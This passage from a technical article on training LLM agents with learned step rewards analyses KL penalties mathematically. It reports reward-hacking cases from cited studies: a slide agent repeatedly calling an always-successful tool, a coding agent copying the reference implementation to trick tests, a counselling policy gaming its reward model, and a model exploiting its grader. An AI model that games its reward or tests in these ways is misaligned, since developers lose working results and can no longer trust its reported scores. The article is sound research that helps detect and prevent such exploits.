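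The second attempt changed the labels on which the PRM was trained. With $\mu$ for the existing policy and $w$ for a weight between 0 and 1, the new label was

$$(1-w)\,\hat{Q}(s,a)+w\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

(The paper writes $\alpha$ for $w$.) The advantage $A^{\mu}$ measures how much an action changes $\mu$'s chance of success. Before the end of the game, and ignoring any discount for later rewards, it is the estimated chance that $\mu$ would succeed after the action minus the estimated chance before it.

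Suppose the noisy labels are 0.7 for "examine mug 2" and 0.5 for "heat mug 2", so the PRM would learn to prefer the useless action. Suppose also that heating the mug raises $\mu$'s chance of success by 0.2, while examining it wastes a turn and lowers that chance by 0.1. With $w=0.5$, the blended labels are 0.30 for examining the mug and 0.35 for heating it, which correctly ranks heating higher.

With that weight, the success rate rose steadily through 700 updates and reached 82.0%, compared with 65.0% for the policy that supplied the estimates. However, the steadier run had far more data, because the estimates for $\mu$ came from 70,000 trajectories, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than the blending. One advantage of using a fixed policy is that its estimates don't go out of date as the trained policy changes.

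### A video-editing agent that stopped finishing its work

Published agent runs that plot a learned step reward and task success over the same training updates are hard to find. The most detailed one besides Choudhury's is in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026). They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, to edit movie trailers using a shell and media tools. For step rewards, they prompted Gemini 3.8 Flash to score each turn as −1, 0 or +1, so the judge was a learned, general-purpose model but not a PRM trained for the task. A separate model and some programmed checks scored the finished edits.

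GRPO combined the two kinds of reward, with a weight of 0.5 on the step rewards. After about 30 of the 50 training updates, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The final policies, tested on 81 tasks from films not used in training, behaved very differently:

| Training | Outcome score | Turns | Tool calls | Cut off by a budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
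| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| With step rewards, fixed weight | 0.334 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| With step rewards, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the agent kept inspecting footage and gathering evidence, and often reached its limit before submitting anything. One possible reason is that the judge gave +1 for new information relevant to the task but 0 for routine file operations. Suppose that, at turn 30, four of eight attempts at a task look at another useful frame and the other four save their answer. After GRPO's normalization and the weight of 0.5, the attempts that look at a frame gain about 0.47 for that turn and the others lose the same amount. Each inspection may deserve its score, but the agent has to stop inspecting at some point to submit an answer.

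Even at a fixed weight, the step rewards improved the score on the longest type of task, which involved sound and transitions (0.239 against 0.201 with the outcome reward alone). On selecting shots, the fixed weight left the agent worse than before training (0.482 against 0.657). Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 gave the best overall score, but Zhao and colleagues chose those updates after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. They also trained each version only once, so the difference between 0.447 and 0.413 is less certain than the collapse in completed tasks.

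### A counselling agent with a retrained reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply, and the average score was the reward for the whole conversation. Scores on MindEval, an external benchmark of mental health support, rose and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.

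Exact figures are reported only for the version that trained on single replies, where the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 after 200 updates. By then, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". In the multi-turn version, the reward model had access to the policy's earlier replies and might have penalized such repetition, but the policy still learned some of the same habits, including asking several questions in one reply.

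Retraining the reward model helped less with counselling than in ALFWorld. Baldo and colleagues retrained it on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 aimed at the habits they had found, then used it to train a policy on single replies. The benchmark score rose and fell again, and most of the exploits were new. The original and retrained reward models were almost equally accurate on test comparisons (78.5% and 78.6%), so test accuracy was no warning that a policy could exploit either one. ALFWorld has an advantage because each new round of labels comes from actual success in the game, while the counselling labels still relied partly on the old reward model, which helped choose the preferred replies.

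### Evidence from less similar agents

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to Choudhury's setup because it uses a trained PRM. Its models cooperate to solve problems over several turns, and a seven-billion-parameter mathematics PRM scores each turn. Training collapsed after only 30 updates. The paper attributes the collapse to reward hacking, but a collapse alone doesn't establish the cause.

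Hand-written rewards can fail in the same way, and the mechanism is easier to see. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent trained to make slides earned 0.01 for each successful tool call. One tool, which reviewed the presentation, always reported success. After 1,000 updates, the agent called it on all 35 turns, earning 0.35 in total and producing no slides. This run had no KL penalty. Choudhury's third stage excludes this kind of repeated reward collection.

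*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned points for searching, citing sources and following the required format, as well as for answering correctly. Between updates 500 and 1,000, its training score rose while its average exact-match score on held-out questions fell from about 26.8 to 19.9.

The closest case in coding used a learned reward only for the final submission. In *SWE-World* (2026), trajectories became much shorter after update 20 because the agent had learned that the reward model would accept short, invalid solutions. This collapse did not occur with a reward model that wrote out its reasoning before judging. This suggests that a more accurate reward model helps, but the experiment did not test step rewards.

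Extra step rewards don't always make an agent worse. *InfoAgent* (2025) added a reward for finding the intermediate facts needed to answer a search question, and reported no significant difference in accuracy. Those facts were known from how the questions were built, so the agent had less room to exploit errors in the reward than it would with a learned PRM.

For web agents, *Web-Shepherd* (2025) reports that success rates were higher when its PRM scored the final step higher relative to earlier steps. It cites this as evidence that the PRM is less susceptible to overoptimization than GPT-4o-mini, whose scores showed no clear relationship with success. But the trajectories came from a search guided by the reward models, with no reinforcement learning against them. A PRM can pass that test and still give high scores to actions that become common only after training.

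## The KL penalty over many turns

A larger KL coefficient $\beta$ might have prevented the late decline in Choudhury's run, but it is hard to say how much larger, because much of the experience with choosing $\beta$ comes from policies that write only one answer. The theory for a single answer extends to agents, with the important difference that the divergence adds up over turns.

### The optimal policy for a single answer

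For one prompt and one answer $y$ with reward $r(y)$, the penalized objective is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

To find the policy that maximizes it, define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

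Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective makes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

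Suppose an agent has to choose one action, the PRM scores the useless "examine mug 2" 0.6 higher than every alternative, and the reference policy examines the mug 1% of the time. The odds of examining it then grow by a factor of $e^{0.6/\beta}$:

| $\beta$ | Factor | Optimal probability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8% | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 403 | 80% | 3.2 |
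| 0.04 | 3.3 million | over 99.99% | 4.6 |

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence. At $\beta=0.04$, a divergence of 4.6 nats incurs a penalty of about 0.18 but gains almost 0.6 in PRM score, so the penalty is too small to prevent the error. At $\beta=1$ it suppresses the error, but it would suppress a good action just as much if that action were equally rare and had the same score. Similarly, *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, notes that if the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, the proxy reward alone determines which one the optimal policy prefers, even if the proxy ranks them incorrectly.

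These figures describe the end point of training, and a run of a few hundred updates may stop well short of it.

Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Copying a coefficient from another paper is therefore risky. For example, *VETTA* (2026), a method for assigning credit to turns and tokens, uses a coefficient of 0.01 on ALFWorld with a reward of 10 for success. Unless the training code rescales the rewards, that is equivalent to a coefficient of 0.001 with a reward of 1.

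GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. If rewards are 0 or 1 and one attempt in eight succeeds, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division triples the difference between success and failure. A KL penalty applied outside the normalized reward is then only a third as strong relative to the reward as its coefficient suggests.

### The divergence of a whole trajectory

The probability of a trajectory has two kinds of factor, the policy's choices and the environment's replies:

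$$p_\pi(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the observation that follows action $a_t$. The factors $P$ are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio:

$$\log\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Averaging over the trajectories of $\pi$ gives the KL divergence. For a given history $s_t$, the average of the log-ratio over the policy's possible actions is the divergence for that turn, so

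$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a setting that covers both conversations and tool use. The idea predates language-model agents, and *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains a similar derivation. The same argument splits a turn's divergence into a sum over its tokens, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) shows for generated text.

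Suppose the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference averages 0.01 nats per token, and each turn has 200 tokens of reasoning and commands. One turn then has a divergence of 2 nats. A trajectory of 30 turns has 6,000 tokens and a divergence of 60 nats, even though the average divergence per token is the same.

The log-ratio between a trained agent and its original model can grow large over many turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The total log-ratio reached about 228 for the trained model's successful trajectories. The trained model's individual actions were still fairly typical of the original model, with an average negative log-likelihood of 12.20, compared with 10.25 for the original model's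 own actions. The log-ratio also counts the reasoning before each action and adds up over the whole attempt.

The figure of 228 averages only over successful trajectories, so it is not quite a KL divergence and is probably too high. Zhu and colleagues report a log-ratio of 26 for the original model's successful trajectories, although the average over *all* of that model's trajectories cannot be above zero. Selecting successes therefore raises the log-ratio, because training has made successes more likely.

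The formula averages over histories that the *trained* policy reaches. If the agent has learned to go into the bathroom, the divergence includes how its behavior there differs from the reference policy's, even if the reference policy never goes in. Choudhury's penalty instead averages over stored histories from earlier play. It limits how much the new policy changes its actions in familiar situations, but it doesn't measure how differently the agent behaves in the new situations those changes lead to.

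### Why long trajectories are held back more

A simple bound shows what the sum does to the choice of $\beta$. The reference policy pays no penalty, so the optimal policy must gain at least as much reward over it as it pays in penalty. If the only reward is an outcome reward between 0 and 1, the gain is at most 1, and therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\frac{1}{\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.04$, the limit is 25 nats for the whole trajectory. That allows 0.125 nats per token over a 200-token answer, far more than the 0.01 in the example, but only 0.004 per token over 6,000 tokens. In the longer case, the optimal policy therefore has to stay closer to the reference than the example policy does. A coefficient that hardly restrains a chat assistant can stop an agent from learning.

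The limit on $\beta$ is lower when the possible gain is smaller. If training can raise the success rate from 65% to 88%, as in Choudhury's main runs, the gain is 0.23, which exceeds the penalty for a drift of 60 nats only if $\beta$ is below about 0.004.

If the agent receives the sum of its step rewards, the limit on divergence rises. With a weight of 0.1 and step rewards of at most 1, thirty turns can earn up to 3 in addition to the outcome reward, so the limit at $\beta=0.04$ rises from 25 to 100 nats. However, developers have good reason to cap the total, since otherwise an agent can earn more by prolonging the task. With a cap, the reward stops growing with length but the divergence keeps growing, so the penalty again constrains long trajectories more than short ones.

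Even without a cap on the summed step rewards, a turn may earn less reward than its KL penalty takes away. At 2 nats per turn and $\beta=0.04$, the penalty is 0.08 per turn, while a step reward of 0.7 with a weight of 0.1 adds only 0.07. The agent would do slightly better to finish early or to behave more like the reference policy. This might have helped the video editor trained by Zhao and colleagues, which kept inspecting footage until its budget ran out, but it would hurt an agent whose task needs thirty turns.

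The reweighted optimum also needs a correction for agents. Reweighting whole trajectories by $e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$ would favour lucky ones, such as those in which the mug happens to be in the first cupboard, and a policy has no control over where the mug is. What it can reweight is its actions:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the expected reward from this point on, minus $\beta$ times the expected divergence of all *later* turns, when the agent continues optimally. Lang and colleagues include this deduction in their own Q-function. An action can therefore lose value because it leads to situations where the agent will have to depart from the reference policy.

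Choudhury's objective gives each action its own Q-value and its own KL penalty. It doesn't sum the penalty over later turns, so the length of the trajectory doesn't directly affect the penalty. A coefficient from single-answer training is therefore a more reasonable starting point here than in an objective that sums the penalty over turns.

Averaging over tokens can remove the effect of length, depending on what is averaged. Suppose a developer subtracts $\beta$ times the mean divergence per token from the outcome reward. The single answer and the 30-turn trajectory in the example then receive the same penalty, $0.01\beta$, but at $\beta=0.04$ this is only 0.0004, which is close to no penalty at all.

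*Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a multi-turn version of GRPO that averages the reward and KL terms together, first over the tokens of each response and then over turns. Both terms shrink, so their balance within a trajectory stays roughly the same. The averaging mainly changes the balance between trajectories, because one with 30 turns now has no more influence on a training update than one with three.

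### Adding the penalty to the reward or to the loss

Nobody can compute the exact divergence between two language models over all possible texts, so training code estimates it from the tokens that the policy actually produced. Let $\rho$ be the reference policy's probability for such a token divided by the trained policy's probability. The two common estimators are

$$\text{K1}=-\log\rho,\qquad \text{K3}=\rho-1-\log\rho$$

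K1 and K3 both average to the true KL divergence when the tokens are sampled from the current policy. In the earlier two-action example, where the probability of the microwave rises from 0.5 to 0.9, K1 is 0.59 for the microwave and −1.61 for the cabinet, while K3 is 0.14 for the microwave and 2.39 for the cabinet. Weighted by the current probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both average 0.37 nats.

K3 is never negative, and it is much less noisy than K1 when the policies are close. If the probability has risen only to 0.55, K3's standard deviation is about 150 times smaller than K1's. If it has risen to 0.9, the two are about equally noisy.

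An estimator with the right average can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out what happens when the estimate goes into the reward, as is usual with PPO, and when it goes directly into the loss, as in GRPO. In the first case, training treats the estimate as a fixed number and makes expensive tokens less likely. In the second, it differentiates the estimate itself. They then trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checked answers:

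| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | Zero gradient on average, often unstable |
| K3 | Biased gradient, partial or full collapse | Biased gradient, stable training |

K1 does not work as a penalty when it is placed in the loss. The reference probability is a constant, so differentiating K1 leaves only the gradient of $\log\pi$, which averages to zero over tokens sampled from the policy. The penalty term therefore adds noise to the gradient but has no effect on average.

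GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, where its gradient is, on average, that of the *forward* divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ at each token. The forward divergence mainly penalizes a policy for abandoning the reference policy's behavior, and it penalizes new behavior less than the ordinary divergence does. If "examine mug 2" goes from 1% to 50% of the agent's actions, the ordinary divergence is 1.61 nats and the forward one only 0.64. At the same $\beta$, the GRPO default therefore gives weaker protection against a policy adopting a rare trick.

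In Shah and colleagues' tests, using K1 in the reward also produced better models than using K3 in the loss. At $\beta=0.05$, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. The tests used single answers with verified rewards, so the results are evidence about stability and accuracy rather than reward hacking.

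For agents, it also matters whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss. A penalty in the reward is part of the return, so training can penalize an early action for divergence many turns later. A penalty in the loss applies to each token separately and doesn't count the later divergence an action leads to, so it gives the agent no incentive to finish early to reduce the total penalty.

Low divergence is not always a good sign. *TurnOPD* (2026) trains agents to imitate a larger teacher model and measures the divergence between the two at each turn. On ALFWorld, failed attempts often had lower divergence than successful ones, especially late in the attempt, because the agent had fallen into loops that were easy for both models to predict. On multi-hop search, failed attempts had higher divergence. If the ALFWorld pattern also holds between a trained policy and its reference, a KL penalty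 in the reward is smallest when the agent is repeating itself.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) improves the estimate by replacing the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact divergence over all possible next tokens. It also derives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. In the two-action example, the improved estimate is exactly 0.37 whichever action the agent takes.

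### Masking text from tools

A trajectory contains text that the agent did not write, such as web pages and error messages. The policy reads this text as context, but only the agent's own tokens belong in the product of probabilities, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) specifies. In practice, training code masks the environment's tokens so that they contribute nothing to the gradient, and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) does the same.

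The mask matters for the KL penalty because the true probabilities of the environment's replies cancel in the derivation, but the two models' predictions of those replies do not. If the agent opens a page of 1,000 tokens and the code omits the mask, the penalty includes 1,000 log-ratios for tokens that the policy did not choose. Their sum does not estimate any divergence between the two policies, and with K1 it can be negative. Training would then reward the agent for visiting pages that the reference model predicts better than the policy does.

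If the penalty is averaged over tokens, the mask must also exclude tool tokens from the token count. Otherwise, in a turn with 200 agent tokens and 800 tool tokens, the total penalty is divided by 1,000 instead of 200, which makes the average five times smaller.

### Choosing the reference policy

The simplest reference is the model before reinforcement learning. Penalizing divergence from it limits total drift and helps preserve general abilities that the reward doesn't measure. But an agent may need to change a lot to learn a task, and with a fixed reference the penalty discourages useful changes as much as harmful ones.

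Choudhury instead uses the policy from the previous iteration, whose trajectories trained the PRM. He compares this with conservative policy iteration, an older approach that restricts each update so that the learned reward estimates remain valid. The argument depends on retraining the PRM each time. If the PRM stays the same, replacing the reference simply weakens the penalty, as the closed-form optimum makes clear. After $k$ rounds with the same reward, each trained to its optimum, the policy is

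$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a coefficient of $\beta/k$. In the mug example with $\beta=0.3$, the probability of the useless action rises from 1% to 7% in the first round, 36% in the second and 80% in the third. One round with $\beta=0.1$ would also raise it to 80%.

Periodic reference resets without a new reward model did better than a weaker penalty in the chat experiments described earlier, although by the same calculation they should be no safer. Real training does not reach the optimum in each round, so the result also depends on the path training takes. Shah and colleagues add that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with a KL penalty and training without one.

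How quickly the reference model changes also matters. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) trained image generators using an older copy of the model that gradually followed the current one. When the copy followed quickly, training converged faster, but the divergence became large and unstable. With a reward for legible text, the model ended up producing plain text on flat backgrounds. A stronger penalty toward the initial model slowed training and usually gave better-looking images. For an agent, a developer could use both a recent reference to keep the PRM accurate and the initial one to limit total drift.

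### Comparisons with verified outcomes

When a program checks success, the reward has fewer errors for a policy to exploit, and several research groups have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training models on long mathematical reasoning, makes the usual argument that the penalty suits chat training, which adjusts a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original, whereas a reasoning model has to change a great deal. *DAPO* also departs from chat training by replacing the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer.

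*RAGEN* (2025) tested the idea on agents in small multi-turn games such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Removing the KL term raised the success rate and lengthened the period of stable training. Even with the KL term, the unmodified version collapsed in several games. The games themselves supplied the reward, so these collapses did not come from overoptimizing a learned reward model. *RAGEN*'s final method also loosens the upper limit on PPO's probability ratios and keeps only the tasks with the most variable results, so its overall improvement does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

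*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) sets $\beta=0$ to let the agent move freely away from its original model. The agent is a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write and revise fast code for graphics processors over four turns, with each version scored on correctness and speed. Even a coefficient of 0.001 could matter if the penalty were summed over tokens and subtracted from the reward, because the model can write 16,000 tokens in a turn. At 0.01 nats per token, the KL for a turn of that length would be 160 nats and the penalty would be 0.16, more than half of the 0.3 reward for a correct program.

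Baronio and colleagues' final agent raised the share of tasks solved with correct code from 56% to 82%. Even with verified rewards, they needed other safeguards. Models found ways to trick the test, for example by copying the reference implementation instead of writing new code, so the team added strict checks to catch this. When they tried rewarding code just for compiling or running, the model produced programs that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. They did not use a KL penalty to address either problem.

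In Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs on fresh samples, performance also improved as $\beta$ fell from 1 to 0.05 in both stable configurations. But the penalty helped when the policy learned from answers written by an older version of itself. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, using samples from versions up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. With $\beta=0.005$, adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss stabilised training that was otherwise unstable. This could matter for agents because their attempts are long, which makes it attractive to keep training while some are still running.

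Many developers now choose a small coefficient instead of zero. *RELACE* (2026), another method for assigning credit to actions, uses 0.01 on the shopping benchmark WebShop and on ALFWorld, where it allows up to 50 turns. *VETTA* uses 0.01 on both benchmarks and on Sokoban, but 0 on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. These are the settings used, not comparisons between coefficients, so they don't show which value works best.

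### Comparisons on learned rewards

The clearest side-by-side test of verified and learned rewards used a very small model and single answers. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter model to combine a few numbers into a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6. With no KL penalty ($\beta=0$), accuracy kept improving when the reward came from an exact check of the answer. When the reward came from a learned model, accuracy improved for 2,500 updates and then fell below where it had started, as the policy produced answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

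When the reward model picked one of five answers to a familiar type of puzzle, it was right 60% of the time, close to the 61.9% a perfect judge would have achieved. Zhang and colleagues also tried a KL penalty but found no strength that worked, because a strong penalty prevented learning and a weak one still let performance fall. They instead restricted the policy to tokens that were likely under the reference model, which is a hard limit on each choice rather than a penalty on the total divergence.

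Another option is to correct the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that optimizing an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty was prone to reward hacking, but that a version fine-tuned to give cautious scores needed no penalty. This result, too, was for single answers.

There is much less evidence for agents trained on learned step rewards. The success rate of Choudhury's agent fell despite a KL penalty, and in an experiment covered below under reward clipping, a policy exploited a PRM despite $\beta=0.1$. Both cases show that a penalty can fail, but neither shows what a different coefficient would have done. Liu and colleagues trained agents on implicit step rewards without a KL penalty, but their method updates the reward model along with the policy, which may partly compensate for the missing penalty. No published study seems to have varied $\beta$ for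 a multi-turn agent trained on a learned PRM and measured success at each value.

The common agent settings of 0.01 and 0 are weak guidance for training on a PRM. Most of the evidence for them comes from tasks where the environment or a program supplied the reward, and the main argument for dropping the penalty depends on the reward having few flaws to exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did use a learned reward in their chat experiments, but they found that the penalty mostly determined where a policy stopped on the curve of reward against KL divergence. A developer therefore has to try several coefficients and measure real success for each, while recording the divergence per token as well as per trajectory. A total of 60 nats over a 6,000-token trajectory could come from a slight change in every token or a drastic change in a few commands.

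## When closeness to the reference policy does not protect the true reward

A low KL divergence does not guarantee that training on a flawed reward is safe. A policy can learn an exploit while diverging from the reference policy by very few nats. Small changes in an agent's actions can also lead it into situations that the reference policy rarely reached, and the reference policy may itself assign some probability to bad behaviour.

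### A rare exploit can be cheap

Suppose the reference policy takes a useless but overrated action once in a million turns, and training raises that to once in ten. The KL divergence for the turn is

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.999999}\approx1.151-0.095=1.06\text{ nats}$$

The action is now 100,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of this factor is only 11.5, and it adds to the divergence only on the one turn in ten when the policy takes the action. The divergence is larger for actions that were rarer to begin with, but it grows slowly. If the action had started out a thousand times rarer, the divergence would be only 0.69 nats higher.

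At $\beta=0.04$, the penalty for this turn is about 0.04. If the PRM overrates the action by 0.6, the policy gains 0.06 on average, so the exploit pays. The optimal policy, which multiplies the odds of the action by 3.3 million at this coefficient, goes much further and takes it 77% of the time. In general, an exploit with a small initial probability $q$ that earns $\Delta$ more than the alternatives becomes the optimal policy's usual choice when

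$$\beta<\frac{\Delta}{\log(1/q)}$$

Here the threshold is 0.043. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy would take the action on only 0.04% of turns.

In practice, the agent also has to sample the exploit before training can reinforce it. Ten thousand trajectories of 13 actions each contain 130,000 actions, so an action with a probability of one in a million will probably not occur. This protection is weaker if milder versions of the exploit also score well, because training can reinforce those first and make the extreme version more likely.

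A developer can also raise $\beta$, but this may block the improvement along with the exploit. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model never exploited its grader before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it did so 49.8% of the time when the prompt prefix matched the one used in training. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of its level before reinforcement learning.

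*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* steers training toward flat regions instead of keeping the policy close to the reference. In these regions, small changes to the policy's parameters make little difference to the objective, and the theory is that reward models are more accurate there. The method did better than a KL penalty in chat training, and it stopped a policy from hacking a language model that judged mathematical answers. These results are for single answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work for agents.

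### Heavy-tailed errors and bounded scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can exploit the learned reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy. A heavy tail means that the probability of a reward above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

The proof takes all outcomes with a reward above some threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. Each of these outcomes is worth more than $t$, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. If the reference policy produces them with probability $\bar F(t)$, the divergence is at most about

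$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so raising the threshold drives the divergence toward zero while the gain in reward remains.

Suppose the probability of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$, and take $c=1$. At $t=100$, the policy raises the probability of a reward above 100 from one in a million to one in a hundred. This adds about 1.5 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. At $t=10{,}000$, the gain is still about 1.5, but the KL divergence is only 0.002 nats. If the reward were normally distributed, the bound from Aouad and colleagues would limit the gain at 0.002 nats to about 0.06 standard deviations. When the true reward has a light tail and only the error has a heavy one, a policy this close to the reference can hardly change the true reward, so almost all of the gain is error.

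The theorem does not apply to a PRM whose scores lie between 0 and 1 when the number of turns has a cap. Over 30 turns, the total score $S$ is at most 30, so there are no outcomes worth 10,000. The entropy inequality that Aouad and colleagues use for normal rewards also gives a limit here. For a trajectory divergence of $K$ nats and any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[S]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[S]\le\frac{K}{\lambda}+\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{\lambda(S-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[S])}\right]$$

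If $S$ lies between 0 and $T$, the logarithm is at most $\lambda^2T^2/8$ (Hoeffding's lemma). Choosing the best $\lambda$ then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[S]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[S]\le T\sqrt{K/2}$$

The possible gain therefore vanishes as the divergence goes to zero, whatever the PRM's errors are. But the bound is loose enough to allow ordinary exploits. With 30 turns, a divergence of 0.01 nats could still raise the total score by up to 2.1 points.

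Implicit step rewards are logarithms of probability ratios, so they have no upper limit. Their tail is still light under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy copy in the denominator. The ratio averages 1 over trajectories from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so the probability that the summed log-ratio exceeds $x$ is at most $e^{-x}$. This bound does not extend to a different reference policy.

The theorem also assumes a deterministic environment. This assumption holds for a chat model, which appends tokens to its own text, but not for an agent whose environment responds randomly, because a policy cannot control which response it gets.

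Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open chat reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards under the larger, 7-billion-parameter model. The highest-reward sequence was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

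Light tails do not prevent overoptimization if the errors depend on answer quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened in the 2022 chat experiments. In one of their examples, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is exact except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, where it has random errors with variance 4. An error of 6 is then far more common than a true reward of 6, so nearly all the highest proxy scores go to mediocre answers. A PRM with scores between 0 and 1 can have the same weakness if it makes its largest errors on mediocre actions.

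### Small changes in actions, large changes in situations

For agents, even a change that is small at every turn can have a large effect on where the trajectory goes. Total variation distance measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose two policies differ by at most $\delta$ on this measure at every turn, whatever the history. A suitable pairing of their random choices makes them pick the same action with probability at least $1-\delta$. As long as they have acted alike, they can also receive the same replies from the environment. The probability that they are still on the same trajectory after $T$ turns is then at least $(1-\delta)^T$, so the distance between their trajectory distributions is at most

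$$1-(1-\delta)^T$$

For $\delta=0.02$ and $T=30$, this is $1-0.98^{30}\approx0.45$. The policies reach this limit if, for example, the reference policy never enters the bathroom and the trained policy enters it with 2% probability each turn.

In a less extreme case, the reference policy has a 1% chance of entering the bathroom each turn, the trained policy has a 3% chance, and neither leaves once inside. Over 30 turns, the chance of entering is 26% for the reference policy and 60% for the trained policy. If the policies otherwise behave identically, the divergence over the whole trajectory is only 0.26 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.01 at $\beta=0.04$. Even slightly inflated step rewards in the bathroom can easily outweigh this penalty.

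The best defence of the KL penalty is that limiting the divergence of a whole trajectory also limits such shifts. If we score an event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the earlier bound with $T=1$ limits the change in its probability to $\sqrt{K/2}$. At 0.26 nats, the limit is 0.36, close to the actual change of 0.34. If a developer could keep the trajectory's divergence to 0.01 nats, no event could become more than about 7 percentage points more likely. But a language agent may drift by tens of nats, and at 60 nats the formula gives 5.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

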